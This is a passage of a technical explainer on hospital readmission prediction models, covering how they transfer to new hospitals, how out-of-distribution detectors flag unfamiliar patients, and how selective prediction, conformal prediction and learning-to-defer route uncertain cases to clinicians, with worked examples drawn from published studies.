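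The model for children without a recent admission did worse than the model for children who had one, so using a separate model did not make up for the missing information. This is the closest these studies come to testing patients with no history, but a child with no recent stay on record may be healthy or may have been in a hospital outside the database.

Of the children with a recent admission, 30 percent return, compared with 6 percent of the others. This large difference raises the AUC of a single model but not of separate models for each group, so an AUC of 0.64 doesn't show that separate models are worse. Carroll and colleagues did not test a single model on the same children, so their study can't settle which approach is better. It does show that separate models need local correction, because the predicted risks did not match the actual ones at more than four in five hospitals.

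Separate models also make the shortage of similar patients worse, since each has fewer patients to learn from. Jiang, Huo and colleagues propose a compromise. For each input, such as blood pressure, they divide the weight for a diagnosis group d into three parts:

β_d = μ + η_M(d) + δ_d

The first part, μ, is the same for all patients. The second, η, is shared by everyone in the same broad category M, such as diseases of the circulation. The third, δ, is specific to one diagnosis group. A penalty pushes each part towards zero unless the data support keeping it, so a rare diagnosis mostly uses the weights of its broader category, while a common one can have its own. In simulations with 30 or 50 patients per group, the better of the team's two versions ranked patients more accurately than the alternatives. With 200 per group, most of the regression methods did about equally well. The idea is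 promising for the man with the heart defect, but the simulated patients had exactly the layered structure that the method assumes.

### Training for new hospitals

A hospital that adopts a model built elsewhere is likely to have more patients who differ from those the model was trained on. *Derivation and Validation of Prediction Models for Prolonged Length of Stay* describes a readmission model for older patients with diabetes. Its AUC was 0.77 in the developers' own data but 0.63 and 0.67 in two outside groups. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports that readmission models for intensive care patients lost between 1 and 10 points when researchers moved them between two datasets.

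The most direct remedy is to train the model further on local data, as Rahman and colleagues did with ClinicLLM separately for each hospital. Hospital 4's AUC rose from 0.512 to 0.572, and its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.22. At Hospital 3, the AUC rose by less than 0.02, but the calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.08. Local training therefore corrected the size of the risk scores much more than how they ranked patients. Adding similar notes from the larger hospitals did not improve predictions for later patients, and training on clusters of similar patients worsened results at three of the four hospitals.

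Many small hospitals lack the data or staff for this. In *Domain generalization for enhanced predictions of hospital readmission on unseen domains*, Abdel Hai, Weiner and colleagues (2024) tried to build a model that would work at a new site without local training. They used the records of 201,688 patients with diabetes from urban, suburban, rural and mixed hospital systems. During training, the method converts each record into a list of numbers and penalises differences between the sites' average lists. This favours patterns the sites share over those specific to one hospital. The team then tested the model on 67,066 patients at a rural hospital whose data were not used in training.

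The new method had an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the best conventional approach. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

An F1 of 0.79 would be extraordinarily high for patients who return. NYUTron's trial figures correspond to an F1 of about 0.33, and those for the Cleveland threshold to about 0.24. The 0.79 is therefore probably an average that includes the much easier task of identifying patients who stay at home. If so, we can't tell from the six-point gain how many more returning patients the rural hospital would find. F1 also doesn't measure calibration, which was the biggest problem for the paediatric models and ClinicLLM at new sites.

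Abdel Hai and colleagues also found that performance peaked with three training sites, so a few varied hospitals may serve as well as many. Performance was fairly stable for three years and then declined in the fourth, so they recommend retraining at least every three years. The AUC of Cleveland's score was similarly steady from 2017 to 2020, using weights from 2015. Neither varied training sites nor regular retraining helps with the widower who has nobody to sort his tablets, because no hospital's data records that problem.

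## Can software recognise a patient the model does not know?

A readmission model gives a score for almost any record, including one unlike every record in its training data. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* notes that the result may look routine even when the data barely support it. Out-of-distribution detection software compares each new patient with the training data and flags any who differ greatly.

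Software is good at recognising patients who are very different from those the model was trained on, such as newborns among adults, but poor at recognising patients who differ in subtler ways. Most of the tests used intensive care records and models that predict death, so their results only partly apply to 30-day readmission.

### From a patient's record to a flag

The software first turns the record into a list of numbers, called a vector. For the 24-year-old man with a congenital heart defect, the list might hold his age, his sodium result, his number of past admissions, and a 1 or 0 for each possible diagnosis. The software then puts these numbers on a common scale. From each one it subtracts the average for that item among the training patients, then divides by the item's standard deviation. If the training patients' ages have an average of 62 and a standard deviation of 18, his age becomes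 −2.1.

Next, the software calculates an unfamiliarity score, which measures how far the patient's whole vector lies from the training data. Developers rarely know in advance what kinds of unusual patients will turn up, so they set a cut-off for flagging patients using ordinary patients who were not in the training data. They run the software on these patients and pick a high percentile of their scores. With a cut-off at the 95th percentile, the software flags 5 percent of ordinary patients, plus any unusual ones who score above it. A flag means the readmission score may be unreliable, so a flagged patient may be at high or low risk.

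### Ways to measure unfamiliarity

The simplest methods measure distance. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the training average, adjusted for how the measurements vary together:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the patient's vector, μ is the average vector in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how closely each pair moves together. For two standardised measurements z₁ and z₂ with correlation r, the formula becomes

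D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Blood creatinine and urea usually rise together when the kidneys fail. Suppose their correlation is 0.8. A patient with both results two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1, while a patient with creatinine two above and urea two below has a distance of 6.3. Each result is equally far from its average in both patients, but the second combination is very rare.

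A nearest-neighbour method instead measures how far a patient is from the most similar patients in the training data, for example the tenth closest. This suits a hospital whose patients form separate clusters, such as new mothers and people with heart failure, because no real patient resembles the average of the two groups.

Density models estimate how common each combination of values is and flag the rare ones. One type, the normalizing flow, learns a series of transformations that turn the training data into a simple bell-shaped distribution, which lets the software calculate a density for any patient. Another method, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the data are around the patient and around the patient's neighbours.

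An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into fewer numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) used one that compressed 56 measurements into 20 numbers. The network learns to rebuild the kinds of records it was trained on, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt records suggests an unfamiliar patient.

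Developers can also train several prediction models, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. If K models give the estimates p₁ to p_K, with average p̄, their disagreement is the standard deviation

σ = √[(1/K) Σₖ (pₖ − p̄)²]

One way to spot an unfamiliar patient is to compare predictions from several models, which should disagree more where they had less data. If five models put a patient's readmission risk at 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 percent, the standard deviation of their predictions is 1.4 percentage points. If they give 5, 15, 30, 40 and 60 percent, it is 19 points.

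Some studies instead use the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest when the predicted risk is 50 percent and lowest at 0 and 100 percent. This is a poor measure of unfamiliarity for readmission, because a typical patient with a true risk of 50 percent gets the highest possible value.

### Confident predictions far from the training data

Disagreement and entropy both depend on the model's own predictions, which can become more extreme as a patient becomes more unusual. In a logistic regression where the log-odds of readmission are −2 + 0.3 × the number of admissions in the past year, a patient with 2 admissions scores 20 percent. If someone types 20 by mistake, the score is 98 percent, and with 200 it is almost 100 percent.

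An ensemble may not help. Three such models with weights of 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32 disagree by about half a percentage point when the entry is 2. When the entry is 200, all three predict 100 percent, so the absurd record looks more familiar than the correct one. A distance method would flag the absurd record.

Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) give a similar example in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*. A model that has learned that risk rises with body temperature will assign an extremely high risk to a patient recorded at 100 °C. They point out that this may be a reasonable way to extend the pattern, even though no such patient can exist.

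Neural networks have the same problem for a related reason. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) explains that a network divides the space of possible patients into regions, some of which extend indefinitely beyond the data. A patient deep inside such a region gets a confident prediction even if no training patient was similar. Combining several networks widens the uncertain zone along the borders, where the networks differ slightly, but predictions remain confident in most of the space without training patients. *BEDS-Bench* (2021), a set of tests for models built on health records, also describes models making wrong predictions with high confidence on unfamiliar data.

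### Tests on intensive care patients

To test a detector, researchers leave a group of patients out of the training data and calculate unfamiliarity scores for that group and for ordinary patients. The detection AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient from the left-out group scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary patient. As with the readmission AUC, 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detection AUC measures only how well the software can tell the two groups apart.

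Meijerink and colleagues used 21,139 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, an earlier edition of the Boston records, and models that predicted death in hospital. They excluded groups of patients from training by diagnosis, sex, ethnicity, or whether the admission was planned or an emergency. An autoencoder had a detection AUC above 0.5 for every group, though for some only slightly. Three ensemble-type methods stayed close to 0.5 for most groups, and their predictions were more certain for planned admissions, which were missing from the training data, than for ordinary patients. When the researchers multiplied one measurement by 10 or 1,000, the ensembles' predictions became even more certain on average, and only the autoencoder reliably detected the corrupted records.

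Ulmer and colleagues tested more methods and added 38,072 stays from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals. They left similar groups out of training, including patients with kidney failure, epilepsy or thyroid disorders, and also tested newborns against the Boston adults. The methods could recognise only the newborns as unfamiliar, and even the autoencoder and a simple density model failed on the other groups.

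The planned admissions in Boston help to explain why. Their averages differed from those of the remaining patients on 64 percent of the measurements, close to the 70 percent for newborns. But a detector has to judge one patient at a time, and many individual planned patients still looked like emergency patients.

Zadorozhny and colleagues, whose task was the closest to hospital readmission, had much better results. Their data came from 15,753 intensive care patients in Amsterdam, and the outcome was death or a return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. They compared six methods, including autoencoders, a normalizing flow and the local outlier factor, but no ensembles. In the main test, the ordinary patients were on their last day in intensive care.

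The flow was almost perfect at recognising patients who were still four or five days from discharge. In separate tests, its detection AUC reached 0.97 to 0.98 for patients on drugs that support the heart or blood pressure, and exceeded 0.90 for COVID-19 patients. The autoencoders and a simpler density model exceeded 0.70 for COVID-19. Most of these patients were probably much sicker than someone about to leave intensive care, so their blood results and vital signs would have differed even though the data did not directly record facts such as whether a patient was on a ventilator. In this respect, they resemble the newborns more than the thyroid patients.

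### Gross and subtle differences on the same data

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) provides the clearest comparison, testing 24 detection methods on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV. To test large differences, it trained the methods on one dataset and treated patients from the other as unfamiliar. To test subtler ones, it split a single dataset, training on patients over 70 and testing on younger ones, or training on White patients and testing on everyone else. In MIMIC-IV, it also trained on patients first admitted to the heart and vascular unit and tested on those from other units.

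The table gives detection AUCs for some of the methods. The last three rows use a network trained to predict death. The "highest predicted probability" method treats a less confident prediction as a sign of an unfamiliar patient.

| Method | eICU: other collection | eICU: ethnicity | eICU: age | MIMIC-IV: other collection | MIMIC-IV: care unit | MIMIC-IV: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
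| Normalizing flow | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Highest predicted probability | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Several methods separate the two collections almost perfectly, but none recognises younger patients much better than guessing. This is partly understandable, since there is little reason for a detector trained on people over 70 to flag a healthy-looking 69-year-old. But when Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one measurement by ten, making the record clearly abnormal, the autoencoder's detection AUC was still only about 0.8.

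The best method also varies with the data. The normalizing flow that did well in Amsterdam had an AUC of 0.32 for the care-unit split, so it usually rated unfamiliar patients as more typical than familiar ones. A hospital therefore can't pick a detector from published results alone.

Detection may well be harder on general wards. Intensive care records contain frequent measurements, while readmission models rely heavily on diagnosis codes and other categories, which Zadorozhny and colleagues say many density methods handle badly. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also caution against applying their results to other kinds of health records. The four studies share an author, Giovanni Cinà, who was affiliated with Pacmed, an Amsterdam company that sells an intensive care discharge tool. Their results are mostly unfavourable, so they don't look like marketing, but other groups need to confirm them.

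### Newer methods

*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from Leipzig, compared an ensemble with a method that builds distance from the training data into the prediction network. Both predicted death equally well on MIMIC-III, with AUCs of about 0.86. The researchers then replaced entries in patients' records with either random numbers or genuine entries from other patients.

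Records with random numbers were easy to detect. The ensemble missed 1.6 percent of them and the distance-based method missed 0.6 percent. Records with borrowed entries were harder to detect because each entry was realistic by itself and only the combination was wrong. The ensemble missed 33.7 percent of these and the distance-based method missed 22.3 percent. That is a real improvement, but the cut-off was so low that it also flagged 30 percent of ordinary patients. It is also unclear whether such patchwork records resemble any real patient.

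Some newer work still uses the easy test. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) trains on 40,406 intensive care admissions and uses 5,357 newborns as the unfamiliar group. Success on newborns would be weak evidence that software can spot an unusual 70-year-old on a general ward.

### Unfamiliar patients with reliable scores

Software that identifies unfamiliar patients perfectly could still be poor at identifying bad predictions. In Ulmer and colleagues' tests, networks trained on eICU patients and applied to Boston patients, or the reverse, predicted death with an AUC of about 0.87, at least as good as on their own data. A detector that flagged all those patients as foreign would have been correct, but it would have warned clinicians against good predictions.

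The detectors barely beat guessing at recognising emergency admissions in Boston, even though models trained without these patients had an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.74 on them, well below the usual 0.85. The detectors did recognise newborns, and most of the models ranked newborns' risk of death worse than chance.

Meijerink and colleagues found that ensembles were poor at recognising unfamiliar groups in general, but had the advantage of tending to be more uncertain about the groups for which their predictions were worse. When the researchers instead removed the patients that the autoencoder scored as most unfamiliar, the AUC for the remaining patients fell slightly. Some of the removed patients were extremely sick, which made them both rare and easy to predict. A readmission detector could similarly flag a man who has been in hospital twelve times this year because few patients have such a record,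 even though the model's prediction that he will be readmitted is probably correct.

A better test is therefore to check whether the model's scores are less accurate for flagged patients. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) argues for this test on recordings of brain activity, where both unfamiliar recordings and familiar but difficult ones cause errors. It reports that density-based methods and measures of the model's own uncertainty both predicted how well the model would perform.

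Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, ran this kind of test on 44,837 intensive care patients at three Dutch hospitals, using autoencoders to measure unfamiliarity. The models predicted death or a return to intensive care within seven days. Every model did worse on patients above the 99th percentile for unfamiliarity. Below that level, the pattern was less consistent. The model trained at Amsterdam UMC, the university hospital, lost accuracy there as patients became less familiar, while models from the other hospitals were less accurate overall but fairly steady.

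A model can give unreliable scores even for a type of patient that was common in its training data, as Dam and colleagues found with heart surgery. About half the patients at OLVG, another Amsterdam hospital, had come for heart surgery. OLVG's model gave Amsterdam UMC's heart surgery patients an average risk of 8.5 percent, but only 2.2 percent died or returned. Dam and colleagues suggest that differences in surgical technique and local discharge routines may explain the gap. If patients with the same record face different risks at different hospitals, software can't detect this by comparing records.

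### Why most flags would be false

Unusual patients are rare, so even a good detector mostly flags ordinary ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 discharged patients are unusual. A detector that catches 70 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest would flag 14 unusual patients and 98 ordinary ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 98 | 882 | 980 |
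| Total | 112 | 888 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 112 flags, or one in eight, are correct. For half to be correct, the detector would have to catch the same 14 unusual patients while wrongly flagging only 14 ordinary patients, or 1.4 percent of ordinary patients.

This example assumes an optimistic detection rate. If unfamiliarity scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, catching 70 percent of unfamiliar patients at a 10 percent false-flag rate requires a detection AUC of about 0.90. The next table keeps the false-flag rate at 10 percent and changes only the AUC.

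| Detection AUC | Unusual patients flagged, of 20 | Ordinary patients flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3 | 98 | 3% |
| 0.79 | 9 | 98 | 8% |
| 0.90 | 14 | 98 | 13% |
| 0.97 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

An AUC of 0.55 is typical of the subtle groups in *Unmasking the Chameleons*. Flags at that level are hardly better than random ones, of which 2 percent would be correct. Even at an AUC of 0.97, more than four in five flags are false. A better detector mainly finds more of the unusual patients, and reducing the false flags requires a stricter cut-off. With an AUC of 0.90 and a cut-off at the 99th percentile, the software would flag about 10 ordinary patients and 6 unusual ones. Nearly two in five flags would be correct, but the software would miss 14 unusual patients.

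The distance-based method that Lindenmeyer and colleagues tested would do worse with their low cut-off. If it caught real unusual patients as often as it caught the patchwork records, it would find about 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag 294 others.

False flags can lead clinicians to discount scores that are as reliable as usual. *CHILD* (2026) proposes limiting physicians' work by asking them to review only cases close to the cut-off. The review range extends further on one side of the cut-off, to catch more of the unfamiliar cases that the software would otherwise accept, and the cut-off shifts as new cases arrive. Whether the software should withhold scores for flagged patients is a separate decision.

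### Warnings in tools that hospitals use

Three Dutch hospitals use Pacmed Critical to help decide when a patient can leave intensive care. It is the tool most likely to warn clinicians about unfamiliar patients, since people connected with its maker, Pacmed, have studied how to detect them for years. Dam and colleagues write that a high unfamiliarity score "could serve as an alert to clinicians" to treat a prediction with caution or disregard it, but they don't say that the current tool does this. There appears to be no documented case of a readmission or discharge tool in routine use flagging unfamiliar patients to clinicians.

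Software can flag an unfamiliar patient and explain the flag quickly enough for a discharge decision. In Zadorozhny and colleagues' tests, every method scored a patient in under 0.2 seconds. Working out which measurements made the patient unfamiliar took longer, from about 2 seconds for the autoencoder to 24 for the flow and 68 for the local outlier factor. This explanation could be more useful than the flag itself. A nurse could see whether the flag is due to a typing error that can be corrected, such as a potassium result of 40, or to a rare diagnosis, which is a reason to doubt the readmission score.

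### Facts missing from the record

These methods cannot distinguish the widower whose wife used to sort his tablets from another man of 80 who has the same recorded data but whose wife still fills his pill box. The software calculates the unfamiliarity score from the recorded data alone, so both men get the same score and it must flag both or neither. Changing the method, the cut-off or the amount of training data would not help.

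Incomplete records cause a similar problem. The woman who caught pneumonia in Ohio has a false zero for past admissions in her record, but zero is a common value, so it gives the software no reason to flag her. Filling in an average for her missing albumin result can even lower her unfamiliarity score, unless the vector also marks the result as missing. We can learn little from the tests about nearly empty records, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed patients with missing values from eICU before testing.

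An unrecorded fact can still affect the record indirectly, for example if the widower has already lost weight or missed an appointment. Staff can also record the fact itself. If the nurse writes in her discharge note that his wife has died and he can't manage his medicines, a model that reads notes could raise his readmission score. Until someone records it, only the people who have spoken to him or his family can know that the score doesn't account for it.

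## Should the model withhold its score or pass the case to a clinician?

When a readmission score may be unreliable, a hospital can still show it, withhold it, or leave the decision entirely to a clinician. Selective prediction, conformal prediction and learning to defer are three formal methods researchers have developed for making this choice. The first two mostly flag patients whose outcomes are uncertain rather than patients who are unusual. In readmission, the patients with the most uncertain outcomes are largely those at highest risk, so a hospital that withheld their scores could no longer use the model to identify the patients it most wants to find.

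Published tests of these methods on 30-day readmission are hard to find. The evidence comes mainly from other hospital tasks, such as predicting death, diagnosis or length of stay.

### Withholding the most uncertain scores

In selective prediction, the software shows a prediction only if its uncertainty is at or below a limit. For patient i, let aᵢ be 1 if the software shows the prediction and 0 if it withholds it, and let eᵢ be 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. For N patients,

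Coverage = Σ aᵢ / N

Selective risk = Σ aᵢeᵢ / Σ aᵢ

Coverage is the share of patients who get a prediction, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A stricter limit on uncertainty lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if the errors are mostly in the uncertain predictions.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which peaks at a risk of 50 percent. Few readmission scores exceed that, so for nearly all patients, higher risk means higher entropy. Suppose a hospital uses a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.70 to score 1,000 discharges, of which 170 lead to a return. On the log-odds scale, the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for patients who return and one for those who don't, with averages 0.74 standard deviations apart. The hospital withholds every score between 24 and 76 percent.

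| | Returned | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown | 100 | 691 | 791 |
| Score withheld | 70 | 139 | 209 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

If the model predicts readmission whenever the risk exceeds 50 percent, it is wrong for about 17 percent of all patients but only 13 percent of those whose scores the hospital shows. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) measures success by the reduction in the number of errors that the system lets through, and in this example that reduction is about 40 percent. But one in three of the patients without a score is readmitted, compared with one in eight of the others. With a threshold of 40, like Cleveland Clinic's, withholding scores would remove the red banner from every patient who should have had one.

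Entropy also does not account for the risk threshold at which the hospital acts. Malalha, Burhanuddin and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Aware 30-Day Readmission Prediction in Resource-Limited Hospitals*, tested a readmission model on 4,500 discharges from two government hospitals. The model missed 510 of the 675 readmissions at a threshold of 50 percent, and 90 at a threshold of 12 percent. At the lower threshold, patients with a risk near 12 percent are the closest calls, but their predictions count as fairly certain when measured by entropy. They did not test withholding scores.

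Better uncertainty estimates help only partly. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on clinical notes from MIMIC-IV to predict death, early discharge and a longer stay in intensive care, but not readmission. Its method penalises confident mistakes and pulls each estimate towards the event rate among patients with similar notes. For death within 30 days, the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of patients the model scores) fell from 2.4 to 0.9 percent, while an ensemble lowered it only to 2.0 percent. Part of the gain may come from correcting risk estimates that were too high, because the comparison models gave extra weight to deaths in training, which tends to inflate them.

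These low error rates are also a poor measure of how well the model identifies which patients will die. For death in hospital, the method's average error was 1.1 percent even though its AUC was only 0.64. Deaths were so rare in these data that a model could predict survival for everyone and seldom be wrong.

### Giving a set of possible outcomes

Conformal prediction gives every patient a set of outcomes instead of withholding scores. For readmission, the set can be "will return", "will not return", or both, which amounts to "may or may not return". The method works with any model and takes four steps:

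1. Set aside n past patients whose outcomes are known and whom the developers did not use in training.
2. Calculate how badly the model's estimate fitted each outcome: sᵢ = 1 − (the probability the model gave to what actually happened). A patient with a score of 20 percent gets 0.80 if she returned and 0.20 if she didn't.
3. Choose an error rate α that the hospital will tolerate, such as 0.10. Sort the n values from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
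4. For a new patient with predicted risk p, include "will return" if 1 − p ≤ q and "will not return" if p ≤ q.

The set then contains the true outcome with a probability of at least 1 − α. The proof assumes that the new patient is interchangeable with the n earlier ones. Her value of s is then equally likely to fall in any of n + 1 positions, so the chance that it is among the lowest k is at least k/(n + 1). The probability that the set contains the true outcome is also called coverage, which here does not mean the share of patients who get a prediction.

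A 90 percent guarantee splits the 1,000 discharges the same way as before. The 209 patients with risks between 24 and 76 percent get a set containing both outcomes, and the other 791 get only "will not return". The sets include the true outcome for 900 patients, which meets the guarantee. The other 100 patients all returned, so the sets miss 59 percent of returns.

Developers can prevent this by calibrating separately for each outcome. *Confidence-based prediction of antibiotic resistance at the patient level* does so for resistant and susceptible bacteria. For readmission, put the average of the patients who don't return at 0 and that of the patients who do at 0.74. To cover 90 percent of the patients who return, the software can rule out "will return" only below 0.74 − 1.28 = −0.54. To cover 90 percent of the others, it can rule out "will not return" only above 1.28. Everyone in between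 gets both outcomes. Writing Φ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, their share is

Φ(1.28) − Φ(−0.54) = 0.90 − 0.295 = 0.605

The share is the same for patients who return, because the two cut-offs are symmetrical.

| Set | Returned | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will return" | 50 | 83 | 133 |
| "May or may not return" | 103 | 502 | 605 |
| "Will not return" | 17 | 245 | 262 |

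About 60 percent of patients therefore get a set containing both outcomes, which doesn't help the clinician. Even the label "will return" is wrong for 83 of the 133 patients who get it, because the 90 percent guarantee applies to patients grouped by actual outcome, not by predicted label. With a better model, the share of patients who get both outcomes would fall slowly, to about 44 percent at an AUC of 0.80 and to zero only at about 0.965. Accepting 80 percent coverage at an AUC of 0.70 lowers the share to 34 percent, but the sets then miss one in five returns. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* shows the same kind of trade-off in multiple sclerosis.

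Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024) object in *Uncertainty Quantification on Clinical Trial Outcome Prediction* that a prediction set containing both outcomes has no practical value, and they used selective prediction instead. They were predicting whether drug trials succeed, but the objection applies to any yes-or-no outcome.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that a cautious decision-maker who has only prediction sets should choose the action with the best worst case. For a patient whose set includes both outcomes, the worst case is usually a readmission without support, so the hospital should offer support. It would then support 738 of the 1,000 patients, while Cleveland Clinic set its threshold to select about 50. Kiyani and colleagues also point out that decision-makers who want the best average result should use calibrated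 probabilities. A hospital dividing a few home visits among thousands of patients is closer to having that goal, and it can at least use the original scores to see that a patient at 28 percent has more need than one at 10 percent.

### An uncertain outcome in an ordinary patient

With separate calibration, the 605 patients with scores from about 9 to 29 percent are assigned both outcomes. They include the 68-year-old woman with bronchitis, whose score of 20 percent is correct even though her outcome is uncertain. More training data or a second opinion on the score might not reduce that uncertainty.

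The woman who caught pneumonia while visiting Ohio has the opposite problem, because the false zero for past admissions could lower her score to 8 percent. The software would then give her the set "will not return", although hers is the score a clinician should distrust. Entropy and a conformal set built from the score can't tell these patients apart correctly because both depend only on the predicted risk. Out-of-distribution detectors use the whole record but would also miss her.

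### Why average coverage can fail a small group

A 90 percent coverage guarantee applies to all patients together. If a group makes up 5 percent of discharges and its prediction sets contain the true outcome only half the time, overall coverage can still be 90 percent, as long as coverage among everyone else is slightly above 92 percent.

Amiri Shahbazi, Baheri and Azadeh-Fard (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data*, studied predictions of length of stay using 61,538 admissions to 3,793 American hospitals. They aimed for intervals that contained the actual stay 95 percent of the time. Standard conformal intervals met that target overall, but for the 20 percent of patients with the most uncertain predictions, they contained the actual stay only 81.7 percent of the time. Widening the intervals for uncertain patients raised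 this to 90.9 percent, and the figure for all patients was 94.3 percent.

Those intervals were still about 16 days wide on average, which is of little use to a discharge planner when the median stay was three days. Intervals from a Bayesian model without the conformal step were less than a day wide but contained the actual stay only 14.1 percent of the time.

The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately, but this requires a lot of data. For a 90 percent guarantee, the calculation needs at least nine calibration patients per group, and nine give a very unstable result. With n patients, the coverage that a group actually gets varies around the target with a standard deviation of about

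√[α(1 − α) / (n + 2)]

For α = 0.10 and n = 100, that is three percentage points. Keeping a group within two points of the target 19 times out of 20 requires about 860 patients, and calibrating separately for each outcome requires about 860 patients who returned. Cleveland Clinic recorded 288 returns among patients with congenital anomalies in four years, so it would need about 12 years of discharges. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues had an average of 16 admissions per hospital, far too few to calibrate each hospital separately.

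*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* used about 500 calibration samples to compare demographic groups in a test on skin lesions. That is enough for an overall guarantee, but a group with 5 percent of the samples would have only 25, and its coverage could easily be ten percentage points from the target.

The guarantee also assumes that new patients are interchangeable with the calibration patients, and repeated records from one person weaken this assumption. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* explains that recordings from the same person share features, so the amount of independent data is closer to the number of people than the number of recordings. The same applies to readmission data, where many patients have several discharges.

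The assumption can fail at a new hospital. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* allowed an error rate of 25 percent for patients who remained ill. The actual rate was 23.5 percent in the internal test but 31 percent in an outside population. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) lists robustness to changed populations as a common misconception about conformal prediction. The guarantee is therefore least dependable for patients unlike the earlier ones.

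### Learning when the clinician does better

A model's uncertainty matters less if the clinician is equally unsure. Learning to defer compares the two. Let r(x) be 1 if the system passes a patient with record x to a clinician and 0 if it uses the model's prediction, and let c be the cost of the clinician's time, measured in errors. The developers choose the rule that minimises the average of

(1 − r(x)) × (model's error) + r(x) × (clinician's error + c)

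Under the best rule, the system passes a patient to a clinician when the clinician's expected error, plus an allowance c for the clinician's time, is lower than the model's expected error. Suppose that in one group the model is wrong for 30 patients in 100, a nurse is wrong for 20, and the time she needs to review 100 patients counts as 5 errors. The system should pass these patients to her, since 25 is less than 30. If she is wrong for 28, the total is 33, and the system should keep them.

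Older rules, summarised in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022), pass a case to the clinician whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold of 1 − c, however good the clinician is at such cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) instead describes how to train both a prediction model and a rule for handing cases over, using samples of the expert's decisions. Training can then focus the model on the patients who won't be handed over.

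This approach can partly account for facts missing from the record. The software can't identify the widower, but it could learn that nurses outperform the model for men over 75 with heart failure and many medicines, perhaps because nurses know who helps at home. It would then pass his case to a nurse even though the record doesn't mention his wife's death.

The training data are hard to get. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) says that training requires both the human's answer and the true outcome for each case, which makes it expensive. In *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions*, researchers asked doctors and nurses to estimate the risk for 359 patients. At a return rate of 17 percent, a sample of that size would include about 61 returns, too few to learn where nurses do better among dozens of kinds of patients. The outcomes can also be misleading. If a nurse correctly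 expects a return and prevents it by arranging a visit, the data record her prediction as an error.

Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, tested a simpler way of handing cases to clinicians, using children's clinic notes from Uganda. General language models had followed Western prescribing habits, so the team had a model write itself lessons from the prescriptions of 50 local patients. They combined the model's answers from several stages of learning and used their level of agreement to measure confidence. The system matched the doctor's choice in 95 percent of the most confident half of cases and 99 percent of the most confident quarter.

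Across all cases, the match rate was 70 percent in one group of patients and 75 percent in the other. The rate for the less confident half must therefore have been only about 45 to 55 percent, so the confidence measure did separate easy cases from hard ones. But Rajesh and colleagues counted the doctor's prescription as correct, so their study can't show whether a specialist would have treated the harder cases better or whether the children had fewer seizures. It also doesn't concern readmission. Its most useful lesson for hospitals may be that a modest number of local cases corrected some errors that would otherwise have required a specialist.

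### Groups that lose accuracy when scores are withheld

Withholding uncertain predictions can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this on image and text tasks, including chest X-rays, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Accuracy often rose much more in groups where the model already did well, and in some groups it fell. The problem was worst when a model relied on a misleading shortcut, such as a medical device in the X-ray that usually accompanied the disease. The model made confident errors for patients without the device, and withholding uncertain predictions leaves those errors in place.

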